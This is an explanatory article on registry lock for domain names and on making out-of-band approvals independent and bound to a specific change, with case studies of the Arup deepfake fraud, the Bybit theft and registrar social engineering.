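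Registry lock is more common among large companies, according to firms that sell it to them. The registrar CSC's *Domain Security Report 2026* found that 24% of Forbes Global 2000 companies used registry lock in 2025, up from about 19% in 2021. Markmonitor's white paper reports that fewer than half of the top 500 brands lock their most important domains.

CSC also reports that 53% of companies using "enterprise-class" registrars, its own part of the market, have a lock. It says this is more than six times the rate among customers of consumer registrars, which implies that about 8% of those customers have one. Many consumer registrars do not offer locks, which must explain part of the gap. But companies that worry about hijacking are also more likely to choose an expensive registrar, so the figures do not show how many would adopt a lock if their present registrar sold one.

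Price does not seem to be the main obstacle for .nl names, since Serverion, a seller, advertises .nl Control at €4.99. Wittenburg does name cost as a barrier for smaller organisations, along with not knowing that the service exists and having to unlock and relock a name. David Ulevitch, then chief executive of the DNS company OpenDNS, told Dark Reading that a lock "can be super-effective, and it can also be a pain".

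Registrars have their own reasons for not promoting registry lock. Cloudflare wrote in 2013 that they seldom made locks easy to request, because a lock complicates routine work such as automatic renewal. According to SIDN, registrars are also reluctant because offering protection against registrar break-ins implies that their own systems might not be secure. Availability and procedures also differ between registries. Some time after the 2018 hijackings, SIDN and other members of CENTR, the association of European national registries, surveyed their colleagues and found that 14 of 27 registries offered a lock and another eight planned to. A company with names under many national endings may have to learn a different procedure for each, and under some endings it cannot buy a lock.

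Demand for registry locks seems to rise after an attack. SC Media reported that dozens of domains registered through Melbourne IT got locks after the August 2013 attack, including domains belonging to AOL, Starbucks and Toshiba.

### What the lock does not cover

A registry can refuse changes only to records in its own database. The Syrian Electronic Army altered contact details despite the lock in both of its attacks, because the registrar, not the registry, kept those details for .com names. Nominet holds contact records for .uk names, and its Domain Lock puts serverUpdateProhibited on them as well as on the domain. A lock also applies to only one name at one registry. Whatever protected twitter.com at Verisign did not cover twitter.co.uk, which still had false name servers about 20 minutes after Verisign had repaired nytimes.com.

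The largest gap in registry lock is at the DNS hosting provider, whose name servers hold the website's address and the mail server's name. Hollenbeck's standard covers the records needed for delegation and leaves other types to possible extensions. When someone edits the mail record in the hosting provider's control panel, the registry normally receives no command, so the lock cannot block the change.

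An attacker who steals the password for example.com's account at its DNS host can redirect the website and mail and obtain a TLS certificate, just as they could after changing the delegation. All three server codes stay in place, and a WHOIS lookup still shows the name as fully locked. DNSSEC may not help, because a hosting provider that signs its customers' records automatically will sign the attacker's changes too.

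Many registrants are more exposed than this example suggests because their registrar also hosts their DNS. A single login then gives access to both the delegation, which a lock protects, and the records on the name servers, which it does not. A thief who can't change the locked delegation can still edit the website's address. CSC claims in its report that a lock "prevents unauthorized changes to your domains and DNS" even when an intruder has the registrar account. That is true of the delegation, but it is too strong for a customer who keeps the rest of the DNS with the same company.

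An attacker can sometimes take over a subdomain without changing any DNS record. For example, a company may point shop.example.com to a rented cloud service, then cancel the service and forget to delete the record. If the provider lets a new customer claim the abandoned address, that customer controls what visitors to shop.example.com see. CSC calls this a subdomain hijack and the forgotten record "dangling DNS". The registrant has to find and delete such records itself.

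A locked domain can also still be vulnerable if it depends on someone else's unlocked domain. A lock on a ministry's domain would not have stopped attackers who reached it through Packet Clearing House's domains, as in 2018. The ministry's DNS provider would also have had to lock the provider's own domains, and Netnod, one such provider, had not locked all of its domains.

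## What makes a second channel independent

Registry lock depends on a confirmation made outside EPP, such as Verisign's telephone call. The confirmation is useful only if an intruder who has taken over the request channel does not also control the confirmation channel.

### The chance of losing both channels

Let A be the event that an attacker gains control of the channel that carries requests, such as a registrar account. Let B be the event that the same attacker gains control of the channel that carries confirmations. To push through a false change, the attacker needs both:

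P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the chance that the second channel falls once the first has fallen. Suppose each channel falls 1 time in 100. If they are independent, taking the first gives no help with the second, so P(B given A) is still 1 in 100 and both fall 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that half of all first compromises also yield the second channel. Both then fall 1 time in 200, which is fifty times worse. (These are made-up numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

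Strengthening the second channel against direct attack does not fix this. For example, a longer password on the approver's mailbox does not stop an attacker who can redirect the mail. Even if nobody could break into the second channel from outside, half of the attackers who took over the first would still get the second, and the figure would stay at 1 in 200.

The probability that an attacker controls both channels also equals P(B) times P(A given B), so a designer also has to check whether control of the second channel gives access to the first. If a registrar sends password resets to the approver's mailbox, an attacker who can read that mailbox can reset the account password, request a change and confirm it.

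Two channels are probably never independent in the strict statistical sense. An attacker who is good at deceiving one company's staff is likely to be good at deceiving another's, even if the companies share no equipment. The practical aim is to keep the probability low that an attacker who compromises one channel can also compromise the other.

### Five conditions

Five conditions help to keep it low. A useful comparison is the current US federal standard for logins, volume SP 800-63B of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user controls and that communicates over an independent channel with the verifier, the system checking the login. Because the standard is about logins, it assumes that the same person uses both channels, but an approver may be someone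 else.

A second channel is more independent if it ends on a different device from the first. If an administrator changes name servers on a laptop and approves the change in an app on the same laptop, malware on the laptop can do both. NIST allows both channels to end on one device, provided that the device does not leak information between them without the user's participation. This is reasonable for everyday logins, since people browse and receive codes on the same phone. It seems too lenient for a change that could lose an organisation its domain, because an intruder with full control of the device can pass information between the channels.

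**An independent channel uses a different credential.** Many organisations use single sign-on, in which one login opens email, chat and other services. A thief with that login can read a confirmation sent to any of them, and an AI agent with access to its operator's email and telephone could read one sent to either. NIST requires the second device to identify itself with its own cryptographic key, a SIM card or a wired telephone line. It bans email for out-of-band authentication, partly because a password alone may open a mailbox. Five of the ten domain sellers that van Hove and colleagues tested used the customer's sign-up email address as the login name and published it in WHOIS by default, which made the mailbox an obvious target.

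The confirmation should travel over **a different network path**, one that the requester could not redirect. NIST bans email partly because someone may intercept a message or reroute it with false DNS answers. A telephone call goes to a number, so hijacking a domain does not normally divert it. Internet telephony may be an exception. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the current standard drops an earlier ban on internet telephone numbers. If a company manages its telephones through a web account that sends password resets by email, its telephones also depend on its domain.

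**Contact details that the requester cannot edit.** An intruder who can change the approver's number in the account will put in their own number before making the request. NIST treats a change of number as adding a new authenticator, so the user has to log in, normally with the strongest method the account supports, and the provider has to send a notice by a separate route. This stops a thief who has only a password from changing the number on an account with two-factor login. An intruder who has hijacked a full session may still get through, and the owner then receives the notice after the number has changed. For a domain worth locking, the registry should keep the approver's details somewhere the registrar account cannot access.

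The verifier, such as a registry or bank, should call the approver using contact details already on file. If it accepts an incoming call instead, the caller has chosen the channel, and the call itself doesn't establish who they are. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) recommends callbacks to "pre-verified numbers" for this reason, as one defence against deepfakes, which are convincing artificial voices and images. NIST allows either side to start the connection. That makes sense when a device proves its identity with a cryptographic key, which works the same way whoever starts. A human voice offers no such proof, and NIST now forbids systems to identify people by voice.

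Even when the verifier starts the contact, an attacker may be able to trigger it. In what NIST calls an "authentication fatigue" attack, the attacker triggers repeated approval prompts on the victim's phone until the victim accepts one to make them stop. NIST used to let people compare a code on two screens and tap to approve, but it withdrew this option because people tapped without comparing. The user now has to transfer the code from one channel to the other. An impostor website can still ask for the code and pass it on, so NIST does not count any out-of-band method as resistant to phishing.

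### Email as the second channel

A registry can give example.com some protection by emailing admin@example.com before it changes the domain's name servers. An intruder who has only the registrar's EPP credential cannot read the message, because mail still goes to the real server until the delegation changes.

A registry's emailed request for confirmation gives no protection if the mailbox is on the domain at risk, the registrar also hosts that domain's DNS, and an intruder has the customer's login. The intruder can then redirect the mail before the registry sends the request. Email to that domain also fails after any successful hijack, when the registrant needs to confirm a request to reverse it. Moving the approver's mailbox to a domain at another registrar removes this dependence, although an intruder could still steal the mailbox password.

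*Keys to the (SaaS) kingdom* (Mau, 2025) describes a domain hijacking campaign that the Australian security firm CyberCX investigated in May 2025. The victims were in financial technology, technology and professional services. The attackers used forged identity documents, including passports, to convince a registrar that they owned a victim's domain. They then redirected the organisation's incoming email to their own server.

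Several cloud services treated control of the domain or its email as proof of identity. Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira and Confluence, lets a customer who has verified a domain find and join Atlassian sites that the domain's users have set up. In at least one incident, the attackers verified the stolen domain, probably by adding a DNS record, and used this feature to give an outside Gmail account the highest administrator rights. They could then have removed every legitimate administrator. They also intercepted login links that other services sent by email, and entered Slack workspaces, from which they messaged people at other organisations.

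The attackers also tried to reset the passwords of privileged accounts, but Mau does not report that any attempt succeeded. In several incidents they took sensitive data and demanded money. Once attackers control the domain, P(B given A) is close to 1 for a service that trusts the domain or its email, even though the victims may have thought of Atlassian, Slack and the registrar as separate systems, each with its own login.

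Mau recommends a registry lock whose check includes an out-of-band channel. The approver's contact details would have to be on file before the impostor appeared, because someone who can supply a forged passport can also supply a telephone number they control.

An attacker can sometimes divert email without touching the victim's domain or mailbox. In *The Hijackers Guide To The Galaxy*, Dai, Jeitner and colleagues (2022) studied the five regional registries that allocate IP addresses, along with a selection of domain registrars, cloud hosts and certificate authorities. Most of these providers let customers reset a password by email. To send that email, the provider must look up the customer's mail server in the DNS. The researchers found ways to plant a false answer in the provider's stored copies of DNS records, so that the reset link went to the attacker.

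Every provider the researchers tested was vulnerable to at least one version of the attack. They estimated that attackers could take over the accounts behind at least 68% of assigned IPv4 addresses and 31% of the domains in the Alexa list of popular websites. These figures are historical, based partly on data from January 2021, and measure exposure, not actual thefts. The researchers hijacked only accounts they had set up themselves or whose owners were cooperating. Some of their methods had well under a 1% chance of success per attempt against a typical target, so a real attacker would have had to keep trying.

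Warnings were no more reliable than the reset links, because the provider sent any notice of a change to a hijacked account to the same diverted address. In one trial, the researchers transferred a block of 1,024 IP addresses out of an account without triggering any alert. Dai and colleagues recommended two-factor authentication by default, with factors that a single attack could not defeat together. This ruled out email as the second factor for password recovery. They also wanted each account to have a contact address that differed from the login address and could not be changed through the account.

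### Telephone numbers and SIM swapping

In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades a mobile operator to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker holds. The victim's calls and text messages then go to the attacker. NIST permits sending codes over the public telephone network, but this is the only method it classes as "restricted". An organisation that uses it must offer an alternative, warn users of the risk and plan for the possibility that NIST will stop accepting it. NIST also advises checking for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card or operator, before sending a code.

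The different treatment of telephone and email makes sense in terms of P(B given A). Someone who hijacks example.com automatically gets its incoming mail, but does not gain control of the approver's telephone number. That takes a second attack, against the mobile operator. The first attack can help with the second, because a registrar account usually contains the holder's name, address and telephone number, which an impostor could repeat to the operator.

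A secret kept outside the account also helps. An attacker who had swapped the SIM card of a registrar's employee would receive Verisign's call but still need the security phrase.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025 and 24,768 of business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate business email accounts to obtain money. Many victims never complain, so neither count measures how common the crime is. The small SIM-swapping total should also give the holder of a valuable domain little reassurance, because an attacker who wants that domain needs to swap only one phone number.

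### Arup's video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what seemed to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arup confirmed that the voices and images were fake (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*).

The criminals contacted the employee through several channels. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written answer to a legislator that does not name the firm, the fraud began with an email inviting the employee to a group call about confidential transactions. The police believed the criminals had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so there was no real conversation. The criminals ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The Standard's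 *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that they also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with local staff. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts within a week.

The criminals had started all three exchanges, by email, video and chat, though the employee may have taken them for separate confirmations. Using different software, and perhaps different devices, did not make the channels independent, because the employee never contacted the real officer by a route he had chosen himself. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that nobody had compromised the company's systems and called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering".

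Prakash reported that the employee discovered the fraud by checking with the head office in Britain. If he had made the same check before the first transfer, using a number from the company's own directory, he would probably have lost nothing.

The Hong Kong police also advise asking a caller to turn their head and watching for distortion. This might have exposed a prerecorded video, which cannot respond. But this test is a poor long-term defence because it depends on the flaws of current deepfakes, whereas a call to a known number works however good the fake is. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, and although he found it unconvincing, he was surprised at how far he had got.

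### Whether more channels help

An extra channel reduces the risk if the enforcement point requires it in addition to the others, but increases the risk if the enforcement point accepts it in place of them. Recovery routes have to be accepted in place of the usual channels because they exist for people who have lost access to those channels. The hijacker of eth.limo got in through a recovery route. Helpdesks can also be recovery routes, and van Hove and colleagues tested how registrars' staff responded to a caller who said that the reset email had not arrived.

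The table uses the same made-up figure as before, a 1 in 100 chance that an attacker compromises any given channel or recovery code, with each compromise independent of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| Both channels required | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either channel enough | About 1 in 50 |
| Both channels required, but one emailed code can replace them | About 1 in 99 |
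| Both channels required, but two separate recovery codes can replace them | About 1 in 5,000 |

If a single emailed code is enough to recover an account, the account is about as weak as it would be with no second check. The owner still goes through both checks every day, which may give a false sense of security.

NIST's rules follow similar reasoning but are inconsistent about email. NIST bans email as an out-of-band authenticator, yet allows providers to email recovery codes that are valid for up to 24 hours. To compensate, it requires users of accounts that normally need two factors to present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, present one code and a working authenticator, or prove their identity again.

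Proving identity again can be enough on its own to gain access to an account, which is then only as safe as the identity check. The registrar in the CyberCX case accepted forged passports. Registrars don't have to follow NIST's detailed rules for identity checks, but the case shows what can happen when an organisation lets documents override every other control.

If recovery were removed altogether, a registrant who lost a phone or left a job might never regain access, and so could not repair a broken delegation. Requiring a second channel also causes more delays. If each channel is unavailable 1 time in 100, a change that needs both will stall about 1 time in 50. NIST advises making recovery rare by encouraging users to keep at least two separate means of logging in, and it accepts that recovery may involve long waits. It also requires providers to notify the user whenever someone recovers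 an account, and to support at least two addresses for these notices. A registry could combine the wait and the notice by refusing changes to a locked name for several days after a recovery, which would give the real registrant time to read the notice and object.

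## Approving a specific change

An independent channel helps to establish that the approver, and not an intruder, has answered. It does not show what the approver thought they were agreeing to. A sound approval has to pass three tests:

- Did the right person answer?
- Did that person see the true request?
- Does the answer authorise only that request?

Binding satisfies the last test by tying an approval to the exact content of one action, so that it authorises nothing else. Binding is of little use if the approver's screen shows a different action from the one they are approving. Thieves stole more than $1.4 billion in February 2025 by creating such a mismatch.

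### Unlocking a name for an hour

When Verisign phones a registrar about a locked .com name, the registrar's employee approves only the unlocking. The procedure has no step for checking the update that follows against what the employee said.

Suppose the registrant of example.com wants to replace ns1.example.com with ns2.example.com, and the registry lifts the lock from 14:00 to 15:00. At 14:05 the registrar sends the change and receives code 1000. At 14:20 an intruder with the registrar's EPP credential sends another update, which points the domain to their own server, and also receives code 1000. The right person approved the unlocking, without being deceived, but their approval covered the whole hour, so the registry will carry out any permitted update that arrives in that time.

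A short window still helps a great deal, because an intruder who could have acted at any time of the year must now act within one particular hour. But an intruder who already has the credential can wait for that hour, and the registrant chooses it without knowing that anyone is waiting.

### Two drafts for automating the lock

Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes EPP and most other internet standards, show how a registry could narrow the approval. Both are titled *Registry Lock Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)*. Wisser wrote the 2021 draft, and Skoglund and Kämpf, who work for the Swedish and German registries, wrote the 2026 draft.

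Wisser's draft offers a temporary unlock that must end at a set time. The lock then returns automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore it. During the unlock, the registry accepts updates but still refuses to delete or transfer the name. The registry can also cap the number of updates and forbid particular kinds, such as a change of registrant.

With a cap of one update, the registrar's command at 14:05 would close the window before the intruder's attempt at 14:20. An intruder who sent an update at 14:03 would succeed, but the registrar's own update would then fail, and someone might ask why. The cap also limits only the number of commands, not their contents, and a single update can change both the name servers and the registrant, as Hollenbeck's sample does.

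Wisser's draft also lets a registry use EPP's "action pending" option to hold an update until someone authorises it outside EPP. The approval then applies to a specific change that the registry has already received. The draft leaves registries and registrars to decide who gives that approval and how.

It does forbid approval through EPP itself. EPP's existing method uses fixed passwords, and anyone who learned the password could approve any change. The Swedish registry has used the extension since 2019. In a 2020 message to the working group's mailing list, *Implementations of draft-wisser-registrylock*, Wisser wrote that Swedish registrars logged in to a web portal to unlock a name temporarily. The portal is outside EPP, but the registrar still approved its own request, and it approved a temporary unlock rather than a specific change.

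Skoglund and Kämpf drop the window and build on the held update. A domain has one or more "registry lock contacts", who are the people able to authorise changes to it. An update then goes through these steps:

1. The registrar sends the update. The registry replies with code 1001 and marks the domain as having an update pending.
2. The registry reaches each contact by the method on record, which may be email, text message, letter, telephone or a token.
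3. The registry records each contact's approval against the transaction identifier of that update.
4. If enough contacts approve before the deadline, the registry makes the change and tells the registrar who approved it. Otherwise the update fails.

The draft's examples set a one-hour deadline and a quorum of two, so two contacts must agree. Silence counts as refusal, which is the safer default when an approver is asleep or an intruder has blocked their phone.

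The approval applies to one numbered update, so an intruder who sends another update starts a new request that needs its own approvals. This limits the scope of an approval far better than a time window does. However, the draft does not ensure that the approver sees the true request, because it specifies only that the contact receives "further instructions". A registry could follow the draft and send a text message containing only "approve update 12345".

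| | Wisser, 2021 | Skoglund and Kämpf, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an approval covers | Any permitted update in a set period, with an optional cap on their number; or a held update | One held update, by its transaction identifier |
| Who approves | The registry and registrars decide | Designated lock contacts, with an optional quorum |
| What the approver must see | Not specified | Not specified beyond "further instructions" |
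| Removing the lock | Outside EPP | By a manual procedure that the draft does not define |
| Status | Expired in January 2022 | Current until 1 January 2027 |

Both drafts are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents rather than standards and lapse after six months unless someone renews them. Skoglund and Kämpf dated theirs 30 June 2026 and intend it for the standards track, but the minutes of the relevant IETF working group's 21 July 2026 meeting do not list it among the group's work.

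The 2026 draft also requires the registry to reject any edit to the record of a person who serves as a lock contact, so an intruder cannot quietly replace that person's telephone number. A registrar may still send an update that adds or removes contacts, or changes the deadline. Since the domain is locked, the existing contacts have to approve this update too, and they need to be told when they are approving their own replacement. The registrar names the first contacts when it sets the lock, so a registry would have to check that those people represent the registrant.

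Skoglund and Kämpf allow a registry to skip approval only for automated DNSSEC updates. Operators replace signing keys routinely, and an approver who gets a prompt for every new key may stop reading the prompts.

The exception may be wider than it sounds. The draft's example is a scanner that looks for CDS and CSYNC records, which the domain's operator publishes on its own name servers. CDS records signal new DNSSEC keys to the registry, and CSYNC records signal which name servers and glue records the operator wants (Brown, 2026, *Delegation Maintenance Automation Status Extension for EPP*). If a registry exempted both, someone who broke into the DNS hosting account could change the delegation with no approval at all. They could already redirect traffic from that account, but a changed delegation would keep working for them after the victim had recovered the account.

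The IETF minutes record that another document, RFC 10026, restricts DNSSEC automation in some circumstances, particularly where a registry lock applies. Brown has proposed separate on-off settings for the two kinds of automation because registry lock products differ so much. A registrant could then let new keys through and still require a person to approve new name servers.

### Amount and payee

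European payment law has required binding for years. Article 5 of EU Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, calls it dynamic linking. It applies when a customer uses two-factor authentication to make a remote electronic payment, and it has four parts:

1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
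3. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The regulation does not prescribe a technique. One way to do it is to give the customer's device and the bank a shared secret key, *k*, and to calculate the code from the key and the payment together:

code = F(*k*, amount, payee)

F is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key *k*. Suppose a customer approves a €500 payment to a landlord, and malware changes the payee to a thief on the way to the bank. The bank calculates F(*k*, 500, thief), finds that it doesn't match the code it received for the landlord's payment, and refuses the transfer. An ordinary one-time login code would not have revealed the change, because it doesn't depend on the amount or payee.

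The malware could instead change the payment before the customer's device calculates the code. The device would then produce a valid code for the thief's payment, and the customer's only protection would be to read the payee's name and reject the payment. Article 5 therefore also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information displayed to the payer at every stage, so that the customer sees the payment the code is bound to.

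For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but its wording does not tie the code to how much each payee receives. If a company approves €50,000 for two suppliers, someone who altered the batch could send €49,000 to one of them, though the money would still go only to payees the company had approved. Dynamic linking also does not protect a payer who is deceived about why they are paying. The Arup employee knew the amounts and the accounts, and would presumably have approved each transfer.

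Article 5 supplements a payments directive that the EU is now replacing. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new rules on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, Parliament still had to hold its second reading and the new rules were not yet law.

### Three signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit tried to move funds from a cold wallet, which is kept offline for safety, to one used for daily business. The cold wallet required at least three people to sign, each with their own key. They signed, and thieves took 401,347 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

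The signers used a web interface made by another company, Safe. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, attackers had deceived a Safe developer earlier that month and taken over his workstation. From there they altered the code that Safe's website sent to users' browsers. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported that the security firm Sygnia had so far found no break-in to Bybit's own systems.

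Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened next from the altered code. The code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When a signer went to approve the routine transfer, the code kept that transfer on the screen but sent a different transaction to the signing device. That transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attackers' own. After the signature, the code restored the routine transfer's details so the next signer would see them too.

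Rivas and colleagues had to infer what the signers saw, but Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, gave a matching account. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* quotes him saying that everyone saw the correct address on the genuine Safe website, and that he did not check the details on his hardware wallet, the separate device that held his key.

Bybit did well on two of the three tests at the start of this section. The right people signed, and their signatures were valid only for one exact transaction. The wallet's program checked that the signatures matched it before acting. But the signers had signed the attackers' transaction, so these safeguards only prevented that transaction from being changed.

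Requiring more signers would have made little difference as long as they all relied on the same website. Once the attackers had deceived the first signer, they were almost certain to deceive the next. The quorum in the 2026 registry lock draft would have the same weakness if every contact read a description from one compromised source.

The hardware wallets were the exception, since each was a separate device and received the transaction its owner was about to sign. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* faulted the signers for approving without verifying the full details there. The criticism is partly fair, but the devices made verification hard. Rivas and colleagues compared how the true and false transactions would have looked and found long strings of characters with small differences. Some wallet models cannot show the contents at all. The clearest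 sign was the operation type field, which read 1 instead of 0, but Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction of that type in January, so even a careful signer might have approved this one.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check on a separate, secure workstation. A script there calculates the transaction's fingerprint, and the signer compares it character by character with the one on the hardware wallet. This would probably have exposed the switch, but it depends on people comparing long codes carefully every time, and many skipped even the short comparison that NIST used to allow for logins.

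Rivas and colleagues suggest making transactions easier to understand. Bybit needed its wallet only to send funds, so a simpler program that couldn't run other people's code could have shown each signer a plain amount and recipient. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against a fixed policy. This service would have to act before the last signature or hold a required key itself, because the wallet executed any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it, and the attackers submitted this one themselves.

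### Who writes the message

Bybit's signers read a description generated on the requesting side, by the same website that prepared the transaction. The enforcement point was the wallet's program on the blockchain, which could not display the action it was about to execute.

Once a registry holds an update, it can work out how the domain's record would change and put that in the message to the approver. The enforcement point should therefore write the approver's message from the same stored copy of the request that it will carry out. A requester, whether a registrar's employee or an AI agent, may add a reason, but the message should label it as the requester's own words.

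This rule requires the approver to trust the registry to describe the change accurately. The registry could be compromised, but an intruder who controlled its database could change the delegation without approval anyway, so trusting its description adds no new weakness. Trusting the registrar's description would add one, because the approval is meant to catch a compromised registrar.

Return to example.com, whose registrant has asked for ns2.example.com. An intruder inside the registrar's systems alters the request, so the update that reaches the registry names ns2.example.net instead. The approver is expecting to hear about a change of name server. A registry that passes on the registrar's description might send this:

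> An update to example.com is waiting for your approval. Reason: planned name server change. Reply YES to approve.

Every word of it is true of both the honest request and the altered one, and the approver will reply YES. A message composed from the stored update would look more like this:

> Registry request 54321 for example.com
>
> Remove name server: ns1.example.com
>
> Add name server: ns2.example.net (a domain you have not used before)
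>
> Registrant, DNSSEC keys, transfer password and lock contacts: no change
>
> We received this request from your registrar at 14:05 UTC. It expires at 15:05 UTC.
>
> To approve only this change, reply 54321. To refuse, reply NO.

The approver can now compare ns2.example.net with the name their own staff asked for. The difference is small, and attackers choose lookalike names, as they did for the Kyrgyz foreign ministry's domain, so the message puts the old and new servers on adjacent lines and marks the unfamiliar domain. An approver working from memory might still miss the difference, so it is safer to have the original work order at hand.

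The line about what will stay the same also matters, because if the message mentioned only the name servers, the approver could authorize a new lock contact without knowing it.

The reply should work only once, and only while the facts in the message remain true. If the registrar edits the request, the registry should cancel it and start again with a new number. It should do the same if someone changes the current name servers before the request is carried out, because the approver agreed to replace ns1.example.com, which is no longer listed.

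A complete message can also be too long to read, which would leave the approver little better off than Bybit's signers, who were shown strings of characters. A registry can keep the message short by requiring that a change of name servers be requested and approved separately from a change of registrant or lock contacts.

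## Manual registry procedures and how they fail

Software could handle most of an approval by holding the update, writing the message to the approver and acting on the reply, much as Skoglund and Kämpf propose. At Verisign and SIDN, however, staff still do part of the work by making telephone calls and reading requests.

The main advantage of a manual step is that an intruder's software cannot start it. Manual steps also take time, which gives the real registrant a chance to notice. An employee can also find a request odd even when every field is valid, for example if a bank that has kept the same name servers for ten years asks to replace them all on Christmas Eve.

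The delay is a problem when the registrant needs to make a change quickly. After Krebs on Security (2020) recommended registry lock, Mark Jeftovic, who runs the registrar easyDNS, objected in a comment under the article that a company whose DNS provider goes down may need to switch name servers within minutes, which a lock prevents. He asked whether a company was more likely to face an attack on its provider, like those by the Mirai network of infected devices, or a hijacker who singles it out and gets past all its other defences.

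For most companies it is probably the attack on the provider. But an outage ends when the provider recovers, while a hijacker may steal the company's passwords. A company can avoid most of the conflict by listing name servers from two providers in its delegation from the start. If one provider fails, resolvers try the other's servers, without any change at the registry.

Manual locks can also be expensive. Krebs put the price at a few hundred dollars, which he called a rounding error for a large company. A reader with .com and .net names replied that their main registrar did not sell the lock, and that another charged an annual fee of 25 times the ordinary registration fee, plus a set-up fee. Finally, a caller can persuade an employee, but not a database, to make an exception.

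### Changes to the root zone

The root zone holds the delegation of every top-level domain, so an attacker who changed the entry for .gh could answer for every name in Ghana's domain. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which ICANN runs, handles requests to change these entries. IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013), last revised in 2016, sets out what happens to a routine request:

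1. IANA checks that the request is complete and clear.
2. It tests any technical change against its requirements.
3. The contact persons for the top-level domain confirm that they agree.
4. Staff check the request against special obligations and regulatory requirements.
5. If the change would hand substantial control to someone else, IANA assesses it under a separate procedure.
6. IANA repeats the technical tests, in case a new problem has appeared.
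7. The change goes into the root zone.

In the last step, IANA's system sends the change over EPP to Verisign, which maintains the root zone (Davies, 2022, *Evolving the Root Zone Management System*).

Only the third step establishes whether the people entitled to make the change wanted it. An attacker who sets up name servers properly can pass both rounds of technical tests, and a forged request can satisfy every regulatory requirement. Staff may still notice something odd, but the published steps do not include a telephone call.

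IANA has strengthened the third step in recent years. Contacts could sometimes approve a change by clicking a link in an email, so an intruder who could read the mailbox could approve it too. ICANN's *Ushering in the Next Generation of Root Zone Management* (2022) announced that each person would have to log in to an individual account to approve a change. Previously, one administrative and one technical contact both had to agree. Since December 2022, the manager of a top-level domain has been able to name more approvers and choose whether each type of change needs agreement from all of them, a majority or a fixed number.

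In October 2024, IANA introduced a second login factor, which is optional for most users. ICANN had postponed it in 2022, partly because it had to work in every country and for managers who might not get in touch for years. ICANN also cited a draft study by outside reviewers, who did not recommend traditional multi-factor login because the existing process already gave similar protection. Davies (2025) explained in *Introducing Enhanced Security and Access Tools for Root Zone Management* that users must first prove their legal identity with government documents, so that IANA can safely restore access if they lose their login. Managers whose software submits requests automatically must complete the identity check and use the second factor.

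These approvals are not fully out-of-band, because requesters and approvers use the same system. An intruder with one person's account would still need a second person to agree, but someone who controlled the system could presumably fake every approval. The system also writes the description that approvers read. IANA's *What's New in RZMS*, a list of updates to the root zone system, records that a fault fixed in August 2023 had shown approvers a change to an organisation incorrectly. The entry does not mention anyone approving the wrong change.

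IANA has also removed some confirmations. Until December 2022, when several top-level domains shared a name server, the manager of each domain had to consent before the server's address could change. Asking everyone must have been slow when one company served hundreds of top-level domains, but it gave each manager a chance to object to a change that could redirect their domain's traffic.

IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* lists each month's requests and their outcomes, so anyone can review them afterwards. In late May 2026, for instance, .samsung gained a DNSSEC record, and a request to change the organisation and contacts for .bb, the domain of Barbados, was listed as "withdrawn". Because the report is monthly, it cannot stop a bad change, but it does make one hard to hide for long.

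### Deceived support staff

On 23 December 2019, thieves contacted support staff at OpenProvider, a Dutch registrar. They said they had just bought e-hawk.net and were having trouble moving it to another registrar. The domain belonged to E-HAWK, whose service helps websites detect fraud. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, one of E-HAWK's owners, gave Krebs on Security the registrar's records of the theft.

E-HAWK's domain had a registrar lock, which blocked the thieves' attempt to transfer it. They sent OpenProvider a screen recording over WhatsApp of its automated system refusing the transfer. The support agent, trying to help, tested whether the domain would move and accidentally moved it to a reseller's account inside OpenProvider. Three days later, after removing the lock themselves, the thieves used that account to transfer the domain to another registrar, Public Domain Registry. OpenProvider's chief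 executive, Arno Vis, said they had targeted the company's most senior support engineer.

E-HAWK received no warning, which Dijkxhoorn attributed to the silent move between accounts. The thieves waited until 13 January to change the domain's DNS settings, and E-HAWK's monitoring detected that change. Because the monitoring covered only DNS records, the company had not known that it lost control of the domain three weeks earlier.

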